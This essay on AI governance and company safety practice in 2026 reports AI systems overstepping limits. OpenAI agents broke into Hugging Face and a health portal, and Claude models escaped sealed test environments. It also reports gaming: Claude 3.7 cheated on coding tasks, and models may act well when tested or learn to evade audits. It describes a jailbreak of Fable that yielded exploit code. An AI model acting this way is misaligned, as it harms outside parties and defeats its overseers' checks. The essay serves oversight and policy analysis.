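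The AI Futures Project proposes mutually assured compute destruction in case an agreement collapses, and it would help a lot if it worked. But it has to work just when the two governments have stopped trusting each other, and each would have to destroy extremely valuable data centres on the expectation that the other was doing the same. Placing each side's data centres near its rival gives it a selfish reason to destroy them, since the rival would otherwise get them. A full halt avoids much of the problem by not building the hardware, although chip factories could start up again if the agreement collapsed.

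### Regulators who explain warnings away

Soares calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he has seen, but doubts it would work as written. His comments, which Zvi reprints, mainly concern how people would react to bad news. He expects humans and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers. He thinks the honest answer would probably be that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people would be more likely to continue than to accept this.

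Plan A relies on transparency to guard against companies and regulators approving a system on a weak argument. People in rival companies, academia and foreign governments, whose careers don't depend on that system's release, can see the evidence and object. This should make warnings harder to hide, but it doesn't force anyone to act on them. Regulators could face thousands of conflicting analyses, and by then whole economies might depend on the next increase in capability.

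Soares still sees a use for attempting Plan A. If humanity were unusually competent and lucky, the evidence it produced might convince governments to switch to a halt, which he thinks has a chance of working. This is a reason to build verification first, since both plans need it and governments don't have to choose between them in advance.

### Political will

Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their treaty doesn't exist. The American presidential race offered little sign of it in August 2026. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Ro Khanna were the only potential Democratic candidates to have expressed any support for a pause on data centres, which is a much smaller step than a treaty with China. But some strategists thought the others were making a mistake. Voters were rebelling against data centres, and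 one pollster warned that the Republican vice president, JD Vance, might take up the issue first.

Many people also reject the premise of Plan A. The journalist Timothy B. Lee finds the plan implausible because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful. Zvi agrees that anyone who thinks superintelligence is far off should oppose such plans, because their drawbacks would then be unjustified.

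Others fear that controls on chips would lead to general surveillance. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* answers that Plan A mainly regulates specialised chips, such as the H100, which costs about $40,000, and that nobody would need a licence for a phone or a laptop. This is a good answer as long as ordinary computers can't train dangerous models. MIRI's restrictions on research would intrude further, because they apply to what people study and publish.

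A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement raised a different political problem. Most politicians don't connect AI safety with China, and one who decided that AI companies were too powerful might nationalise them. American law arguably allows this, and voters who dislike the companies would find it easier to understand than Plan A. Nationalisation could become the national project that MIRI describes, with all its dangers, or it could make a deal with China easier by giving the American government direct control over what it was promising.

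Supporters of Plan A mostly accept that it is unlikely to be adopted in full. Greenblatt, one of its co-authors, thinks it is still worth pushing for because a partial version could help and could lead to better ones. He considers verification and strong transparency the core of the plan. Alexander adds that governments in a crisis tend to use whatever plan is ready. That is a reason to develop inspection technology now, though the crisis may still come too late. The technology would take one to two years to develop, and under the faster forecasts there may be no more time than that.

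## What governments have done so far

Plan A and MIRI's treaty both need governments to notice a danger early and act on it together. Soares's condition requires only that no government blunders in a way that stops a group that would otherwise have succeeded.

Both plans rely on the stronger form of the condition, which requires governments to restrain unsafe development wherever it might happen. Kokotajlo said on Lawfare's podcast in August 2026 that a law that only made companies more transparent would be good but wouldn't change the situation much, because the companies would still be racing.

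A government that does nothing meets Soares's condition but not the stronger one. The two conditions can also conflict, because an official who can halt a dangerous training run can also halt a careful one. Someone who trusts the leading developer will worry mostly about officials halting a careful run. But if leads last only months, even a careful developer that no government interferes with will run out of time, so Soares's condition probably isn't enough by itself.

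### Obstruction and takeover

Antitrust law is the most obvious way a government could accidentally obstruct cooperation between AI developers on safety. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids American competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a court might decide that an agreement to delay new AI models does this. Safety may not be a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap and dangerous structures, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself could be harmful.

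The US government has made it easier before for companies to work together without fear of antitrust action. In March 2020, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) promised to tell companies within seven days whether they would challenge a proposed joint project against COVID-19. Private parties can still sue even if the agencies don't, however, so a lasting agreement between AI companies would carry much less legal risk with an antitrust exemption from Congress.

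A government could also take over a leading project and run it badly. Nationalisation might improve security and end the race between domestic companies. But the new managers might put military uses first or set deadlines around elections, and the project could lose foreign researchers who can't get a security clearance. If the staff who understand the alignment problem leave, the government will own the world's most capable system without the people most likely to notice problems with it.

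### The pandemic as evidence

Soares's main evidence that governments will handle AI badly is the American response to COVID-19. He writes that the federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens not to use such equipment. Each claim has some basis, but he overstates all three.

In early February 2020, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) sent laboratories a test with a faulty component. Other laboratories could have used their own tests, but because a public health emergency had been declared, they first needed authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For most of February, this licensing requirement had about the same effect as a ban. The FDA relaxed it on 29 February, more than five weeks after the first confirmed American case.

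The claim about confiscation rests on accounts by governors and hospitals. Charlie Baker, the governor of Massachusetts, said that federal authorities took three million masks his state had ordered after the shipment reached the Port of New York. The federal emergency agency denied seizing supplies from states. The warning came on 29 February, when the Surgeon General told the public to stop buying masks, partly to save them for health workers. On 3 April, the CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone. The warning was a bad mistake, but it told the general public, not nurses, to go without masks.

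The same government also did very well that year at speeding up the development of a COVID-19 vaccine. Scientists in China published the virus's genome in January 2020, and the first volunteer received an experimental American vaccine on 16 March. Operation Warp Speed, a federal programme announced in May, paid manufacturers to produce doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. The FDA authorised the first one on 11 December. The previous record for developing a vaccine was about four years, set with mumps in the 1960s.

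Governments also showed that they could restrain industry. In March 2020, many closed borders, schools and businesses within a couple of weeks, at enormous cost to politically influential companies.

General incompetence is therefore too simple an explanation. The vaccine programme had a clear goal, clinical trials to show whether anyone had reached it, and companies that wanted to do what the government was paying them to do. The closures came after people had seen hospitals fill up in northern Italy. Testing went wrong when officials needed to abandon their normal procedure before the danger was obvious.

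AI resembles the testing problem more than the vaccine, because no trial can yet show that a highly capable system is aligned, and restraint means asking companies to give up something they want. Still, the vaccine gives some reason to expect that governments could quickly fund verification technology or safety research once they decided they needed it. The closures suggest that even very harsh restrictions are possible, but only if the harm becomes visible while there is still time to respond.

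Later events mostly support Soares's complaint that the world wasted the pandemic as a warning shot. World Health Organization members did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak, and the United States had withdrawn from the negotiations.

If AI follows this pattern, an incident that frightens officials but kills nobody should lead to inquiries, promises and perhaps quick action on a narrow, easily named problem, but not to lasting limits on the industry. A disaster with many deaths might lead to much harsher measures. The events of 2026 allow a test of the first prediction.

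### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

The American government took its most forceful action of the year before the summer's incidents. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that was offered to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals access to both models, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

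The US government's directive to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

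Anthropic gave a fuller account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), when the controls ended. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got it to identify a number of software vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration.

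Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. The government disagreed, but gave outsiders little evidence to judge by. S&P Global reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the responsible under secretary, told members of Congress that the order was based on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He declined to confirm or deny a newspaper report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House first. Kessler's bureau relied on another part of the department for the assessment, and he pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers later tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extremely strong.

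Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to block the reported technique. It works in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after the order. The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for future models.

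According to the same article, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and limited it to vetted partners. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the government picking the customers". So for a few weeks the US government controlled the release of models from two leading developers, although Congress had passed no law for that purpose.

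#### The legal basis

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein considered the government's authority plausible and the facts unclear. The likely basis for that authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Just Security explains that this law lets the Commerce Department send a company a private letter saying it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China.

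An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog doubts that this works for a model running on its developer's own computers. A user who sends Fable a question receives an answer, but the model stays on those computers. The order required a licence for the models themselves, and the department has previously said that merely having potential access to a controlled item does not count as a release. A future order could therefore fail in court if a developer challenged it.

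R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* makes the practical objection that export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. The argument is strong for open-weight models but weaker for Fable, because Anthropic's servers were a chokepoint and the company had shut off access worldwide by midnight.

#### What the order did to the two conditions

The speed of the order is encouraging for the stronger condition, because a government took the world's most advanced commercial model off the market in an evening. But the order was about misuse by foreigners. It let Anthropic's American employees keep using the models, including to build their successors, so it would have done little against a system that was dangerous because of its own goals.

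The episode is more worrying for Soares's condition. The order came on a Friday evening, without a detailed explanation, and required Anthropic to lock out its own foreign researchers. If this happened to a careful developer in the middle of its most important alignment work, while its rivals carried on, 18 lost days would be about a fifth of the three months of lead the developer could use in the earlier worked example.

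Anthropic thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. It is also drafting a common scale for jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. A common scale could make the next government intervention less arbitrary, but it would measure only the danger from misuse.

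### After the summer's incidents

In July, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Australia later said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. These incidents are close to what people have long called a warning shot, because AI systems attacked outsiders in ways their developers had not intended, though the damage was modest.

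US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the breach, Axios reported in *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). An inquiry can uncover evidence and prepare the way for a law, but it can't stop a model.

The FTC potentially has more power. It can sue over unfair or deceptive practices, and in 2021 it made the photo company Everalbum delete algorithms built from its users' pictures. In *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (September 2026), Reuters reported that an official had confirmed an investigation of the whole industry. According to Axios' *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (September 2026), the investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, so it is poor evidence that the attack moved the agency to act.

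On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord under which each company is to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a responsible committee of its board. The Associated Press described it as a promise to "self-police" in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026). Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Outside auditors could be valuable if the companies give them real access, but nobody can enforce the accord in court.

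So far, the prediction drawn from the pandemic looks about right. The government acted within days on a narrow software problem it could describe in one sentence. After hundreds of agents attacked an outside company, it opened inquiries and accepted promises, but no new law followed. Soares would probably say he expected this.

Four or five months is a short time for legislation, however, and Congress is slow even on subjects that nearly everyone cares about. Some of the developers also paused parts of their work after the incidents, which may have made new rules seem less urgent. Nobody died in the incidents, so they show how governments respond to a fairly mild warning and are weak evidence of how they would respond to a severe one.

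### Talks between Washington and Beijing

The incidents may have had more effect on diplomacy. In late September, the United States and China announced a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), by the staff of ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both official versions. The American version uses the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The United States promised the next exchange "by November 2026", and China promised it for that month.

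A channel of this kind could keep officials in Beijing from mistaking an accident for a deliberate attack, for example if an American company's agents escaped during a test and disabled a Chinese hospital. But VOA's experts say much of the preparation still has to be done. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government first needs a domestic system that makes major AI companies report serious incidents. The two sides must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff to do this. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the relationship may not allow much more than the modest results in September.

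Before the leaders met again in November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). If this happens, it could be a small first step towards the inspections a treaty would need, because inspectors also have to agree on what a good test is.

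Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes him as saying that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions". The agreement he described goes further than a 2024 statement by Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Chinese state news agency was vaguer, saying that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control.

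The Chinese government's summary promised more cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue. At a meeting of Asian and Pacific leaders that same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain the technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Such rules would include an agreement to slow down AI development.

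The only binding measure that week was a new American rule on chip exports. According to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, it requires licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from using American chips through foreign data centres. It might lengthen the American lead, which would help if American developers spent the extra time on safety, but it doesn't require them to. China threatened countermeasures, so the rule may also make the cooperation that Plan A depends on less likely.

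### What the law can already do

Binding laws on frontier AI exist, and most predate the incidents. Governments also have the voluntary accord and the export controls they used on Fable. These measures differ a lot in what they can stop.

| Measure | Status | Can it block a release? | Can it stop training or use inside the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Enforceable since August 2026 | Yes, within the EU | Largely no |
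| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No | No |
| US export controls | In force; legal reach over hosted models disputed | Yes, in practice | Only for foreign staff |
| White House accord | Voluntary | No | No |

The European rules are the strongest laws written for AI. They presume that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and a year later the European Commission gained the power to enforce them. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

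In July 2026, the EU postponed other parts of the Act. The new dates for "high-risk" systems, such as those used to screen job applicants or decide who gets credit, are December 2027 and August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The delay matters for people whose applications these systems assess, but it hardly affects the danger from a misaligned frontier model.

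The Act's more serious weakness is that it regulates what companies put on the European market and mostly exempts earlier research and development. An American company could train a dangerous system at home and use it only to build the next one. If the greatest risk comes from AI that automates AI research, the Commission's power to recall a product may apply too late.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also protects whistleblowers. Unusually, developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Officials might therefore learn about a dangerous system before its release, but they couldn't order the company to stop. The maximum penalty of $1 million per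 violation is small for a frontier developer.

New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026). The legislature first passed a version that would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped this ban. California's legislature passed a comparable ban in 2024 as part of SB 1047, which also required developers to be able to shut their models down, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

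The federal government has also tried to weaken the states' role. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A single national standard would be easier for companies to follow, but Congress has not passed one to replace any state laws the courts strike down.

Britain's AI Security Institute is one of the best government bodies for testing frontier models, but it depends on developers to cooperate. The government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI. A week later, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Until Parliament passes such a law, a developer can release a model even after the institute has told it that the model is dangerous.

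## Alignment work as part of building and releasing models

Few laws can stop a developer from training or releasing a dangerous model, so the people best placed to do so work for the company building it. Soares's list requires alignment work to be a central input into how that company builds and deploys its system. A company fails this condition if it trains the most capable model it can, gives a safety team a few weeks to examine it, and releases it whatever the team finds.

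"Central input" is vague, but four questions make it easier to check:

- **Access.** Do alignment researchers have the company's most capable models, including unreleased ones, and enough computing power to study them?
- **Influence.** Does the company change how it trains a model because of what they find?
- **Authority.** Can their findings delay or stop a training run or a release?
- **Durability.** Does all this survive when a rival is ahead or a delay costs a lot of money?

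A company can do well on one of these tests and badly on another. A large alignment team that only publishes papers has access but no influence, and a team that can block releases but never sees the training data won't know when to use its authority. Durability matters most in Soares's scenario, because he expects the dangerous system to arrive when the company is under extreme pressure. A company could pass all four tests and still fail if its researchers had no good solution to offer.

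### Why alignment can't wait until the end

MIRI claimed that aligning most kinds of AGI after building them would delay developers by years. This claim is closely tied to its demand that developers understand how their system works. MIRI wanted them to state and check every assumption behind their account of why the system is safe, and to make only changes that leave them able to explain it.

If developers don't work this way, every gain in capability adds machinery that nobody understands. Once they discover that the finished system has the wrong goals, they have no faulty part to replace. They would have to return to a design they can understand and rebuild its capabilities, which could easily take years.

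Today's large neural networks are the kind of system MIRI was worried about, but developers train them in stages, and some stages are easier to repeat than others. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text. Fine-tuning then shapes its behaviour, partly through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards the model for completing tasks. If fine-tuning causes a problem, the developer can keep the pretrained model and redo only the fine-tuning. MIRI's estimate is more plausible for problems that fine-tuning can't fix, or that nobody notices until much later.

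The alignment tax is the extra expense, delay or lost capability that comes from making a system aligned. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a rare public figure for one part of it. The company's monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, where inference means running a model rather than training it.

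With a fixed number of chips, a company that pays this can do 1/1.2, or about 83%, of the work it could do otherwise. In Greenblatt's model, research progress is proportional to compute raised to the power of 0.45, so the pace falls to

0.83^0.45 ≈ 0.92

of what it was, a loss of about one month a year. This overstates the cost of monitoring, since inference is only part of what the company uses its chips for, but monitoring is also only part of the tax. A company with a four-month lead can afford to lose a month a year, but it can't afford a redesign that takes several years. Most of the case for doing alignment work early rests on that difference.

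A company is also more likely to keep using alignment methods if the alignment tax is low. *The Checklist* (2024), by the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman, warns against alignment methods that need so much expert supervision that the company couldn't sell its models widely. Bowman wants methods that work outside the laboratory too, partly so that the company stays in business.

### Catching a misaligned model during training

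Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, an essay from 2025, accepts that nobody is likely to understand alignment in time to know beforehand whether a training run will produce an aligned model. It proposes that developers concentrate on catching failures and correcting them, like the bumpers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. The procedure is for models about as capable as human experts:

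1. The developer takes a pretrained model and fine-tunes it to be helpful, honest and harmless.
2. At several points during fine-tuning, researchers audit it with many methods at once. Some methods examine the network's internal workings, and others try to provoke bad behaviour.
3. If an audit turns up a warning sign, they look for the cause in the training logs, the data and earlier checkpoints (saved copies of the model).
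4. They go back to a checkpoint from before the problem, change the training and try again.
5. They repeat this until no audit finds anything. If attempts keep failing in the same way, they change the plan and explain as well as they can why alignment doesn't seem to be working.
6. The company releases the model gradually and keeps monitoring it. A serious warning sign sends everyone back to step 3.

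When alignment work is part of building and releasing models, developers use alignment researchers' findings to decide how to run the next round of training. Anthropic did a small version of this with Claude 3.7. Auditors found that partly trained versions of the model were cheating on programming tasks, and Anthropic partly fixed the problem by changing the fine-tuning.

The obvious danger is that the loop eventually produces a model that is merely good at passing audits. Suppose each attempt gives an aligned model with probability a and a misaligned model that passes every audit with probability u. In all other cases the audits catch the problem and the developer tries again. The model that finally passes is then misaligned with probability

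u / (a + u)

If a is 50% and u is 1%, this is about 2%, and the developer needs two attempts on average. If a is 1%, this rises to 50%, and the developer needs 50. A long series of failures is therefore a bad sign, even if the last attempt looks perfect.

These numbers are invented, and the formula assumes that u stays the same across attempts. In practice u may rise, because researchers who keep adjusting the training until an audit finds nothing may end up training the model to hide from that audit. *Putting up Bumpers* acknowledges this problem and suggests that a developer with a full set of excellent audits might run the loop thousands of times without spoiling them, while one with only two or three might spoil them after a handful of rounds. It also predicts that the method will start to fail once models are much better than people at reasoning about AI safety.

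The essay openly acknowledges commercial pressure. It says that when a warning sign is ambiguous, how deeply developers investigate should depend partly on whether competitors are already taking greater risks. The plan also works only if competition leaves developers enough time for the work, which the procedure itself can't ensure.

### Tests and thresholds before a release

Developers release each major model with a system card that describes what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. For frontier models, these tests now include checks for deception, cheating and going beyond the user's instructions. A bad result can delay the release, so in principle the tests give alignment researchers some authority.

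External tests of a model's final version come late, however. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why they aren't enough. Employees may use a dangerous model inside the company long before its release. The danger also depends on the company's monitoring and procedures, which testers can't judge from the model alone. Finally, the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

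Safety frameworks are meant to specify in advance when a developer must stop developing or deploying a model. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the published policies set conditions for halting both if safeguards are inadequate. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company can't release a model that reaches the "High" level in a dangerous capability area until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. At the "Critical" level, it also needs such safeguards during development, even if it never intends to release the model.

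Alignment researchers don't make the final decision on safeguards, though. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI's own leaders recommends safeguards, the company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. Executives are a natural choice to decide because they answer for the whole company, but they are also under the most commercial pressure. When OpenAI adopted this version of the framework in April 2025, The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted reports that the company had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI's head of preparedness said automation had helped to strike a good balance.

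In *The Checklist*, Bowman proposes a good test for such a policy, the LeCun Test, named after the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If another company adopted the policy and put someone in charge of it who thinks worries about AGI safety are mostly nonsense, the policy should still keep that company safe, or at least make its failure obvious to everyone. A policy that lets the leadership overrule safety advice, or lower the standard when a rival ignores it, would probably fail this test.

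In November 2026, OpenAI proposed common thresholds for the whole industry. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. OpenAI would measure progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that these scores are hard to compare between laboratories and miss some improvements in reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A developer could therefore cross a threshold without a corresponding change in its model's perplexity score.

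### Safety cases before training continues

A safety case requires the developer to show that a system is safe enough before work goes ahead, whereas a threshold stops work only after someone finds evidence of danger. Safety cases come from safety-critical industries (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop as well as to deploy, where development includes training and fine-tuning.

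Safety cases could also direct research. Bowman wants companies to keep a few draft cases for situations they may face, and to choose alignment projects by the gaps they would fill in those drafts. If a missing result delays the next training run, executives have a selfish reason to give the researchers what they need.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI moved some way towards this with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict, and it doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as safety cases for aviation or nuclear power.

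The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes guidelines under which developers should clean up their training tasks so that models aren't rewarded for cheating. They should also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set a rate at which development can't proceed further. The automated graders that assign rewards shouldn't see the model's step-by-step reasoning, because the model could otherwise learn to make its reasoning look good to them. Developers should also keep records that nobody can alter and use a monitoring system that can pause a training run automatically.

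These rules would give alignment researchers influence in the middle of training, where Apollo Research says outside testers had been missing. But the guidelines apply only to RL training and don't cover use of the model by employees or customers. By November, OpenAI had gone further with *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before its release. OpenAI staff still judge the argument their colleagues wrote, and the post says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the result.

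### Outside evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators are supposed to reduce this dependence on the company's own judgement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a team from METR had begun work with roughly the same access as an employee. Anthropic's reason is that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or competitors, but outsiders can look at the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

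CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic has given six METR employees company computers, office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, though they can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may criticise these in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Other evaluators start with less access, and those in the lowest of the three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish.

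OpenAI followed a month later with narrower arrangements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed.
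- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal alignment tests.
- Goodfire is examining what happens inside the models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

Altman had promised employee-like access in September. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four seem allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal chat. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

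Apollo also can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, as Apollo explains in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) rightly calls this right to describe its own limits essential, since readers would otherwise mistake a gap in access for a finding of no problems.

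Shortly before these contracts, OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputes this. Whoever is right, evaluators learn much less at a company where employees think they could be fired for talking to evaluators.

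Financial ties may also compromise evaluators. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named, runs a joint business group with the company, and Anthropic pays for its evaluation work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions an open letter in which evaluators argued that nobody should assess a laboratory with which they do other significant business. METR and Apollo have fewer such ties, but they can only publish what they find, and the companies still decide whether to train or release a model.

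### How the companies did in 2026

Between July and December, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted their work or held back a model several times.

| Company | What stopped | When | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Internal use of a long-running model | Before 20 July | Not given; limited use has resumed |
| OpenAI | RL training of models meant for release | After the July incident | Two weeks |
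| OpenAI | Largest planned RL run | After the July incident | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments | Announced 31 August | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 20 September | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Reported 28 September | Still held back on 18 November |
| Anthropic | Start of the next pretraining run | November | About six weeks, until January |

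#### The long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to keep working on a task for a long time. When employees tried it, they saw failures that the company's tests had not covered, and OpenAI withdrew their access. Before limited use resumed, researchers turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and added monitoring of whole working sessions. This is a good example of alignment work influencing how a model is built and used, and it resembles the bumpers procedure quite closely. It also shows that tests before release can miss problems that people find by using the model.

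#### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the same month, which is strong evidence against such influence. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and left many training runs and experiments in which models used tools unmonitored.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, judging by later tests, the protections on the company's released products would have prevented the incident. The company therefore already had roughly the safeguards it needed, but had not made them part of how it developed models.

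OpenAI's response was much better. It immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. The two-week pause in RL training followed. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations in which its stronger models use tools. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity, which gives them real authority over training runs. Alignment and safety projects moved to the more secure systems first, so their researchers kept access while much of the other work waited.

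Anthropic had similar trouble when Claude models got out of test environments that were supposed to be sealed and into the systems of outside organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), the company announced that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. This is some evidence that alignment concerns can stop work on models, but Anthropic discovered the danger only after its models had reached other people's computers.

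#### The release of GPT-6 Astra

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, as its framework requires. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later.

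The delay is evidence that alignment work had authority over the release, because a threshold written more than a year earlier slowed the company's most important product. But only 27 days passed between the first warning and the release.

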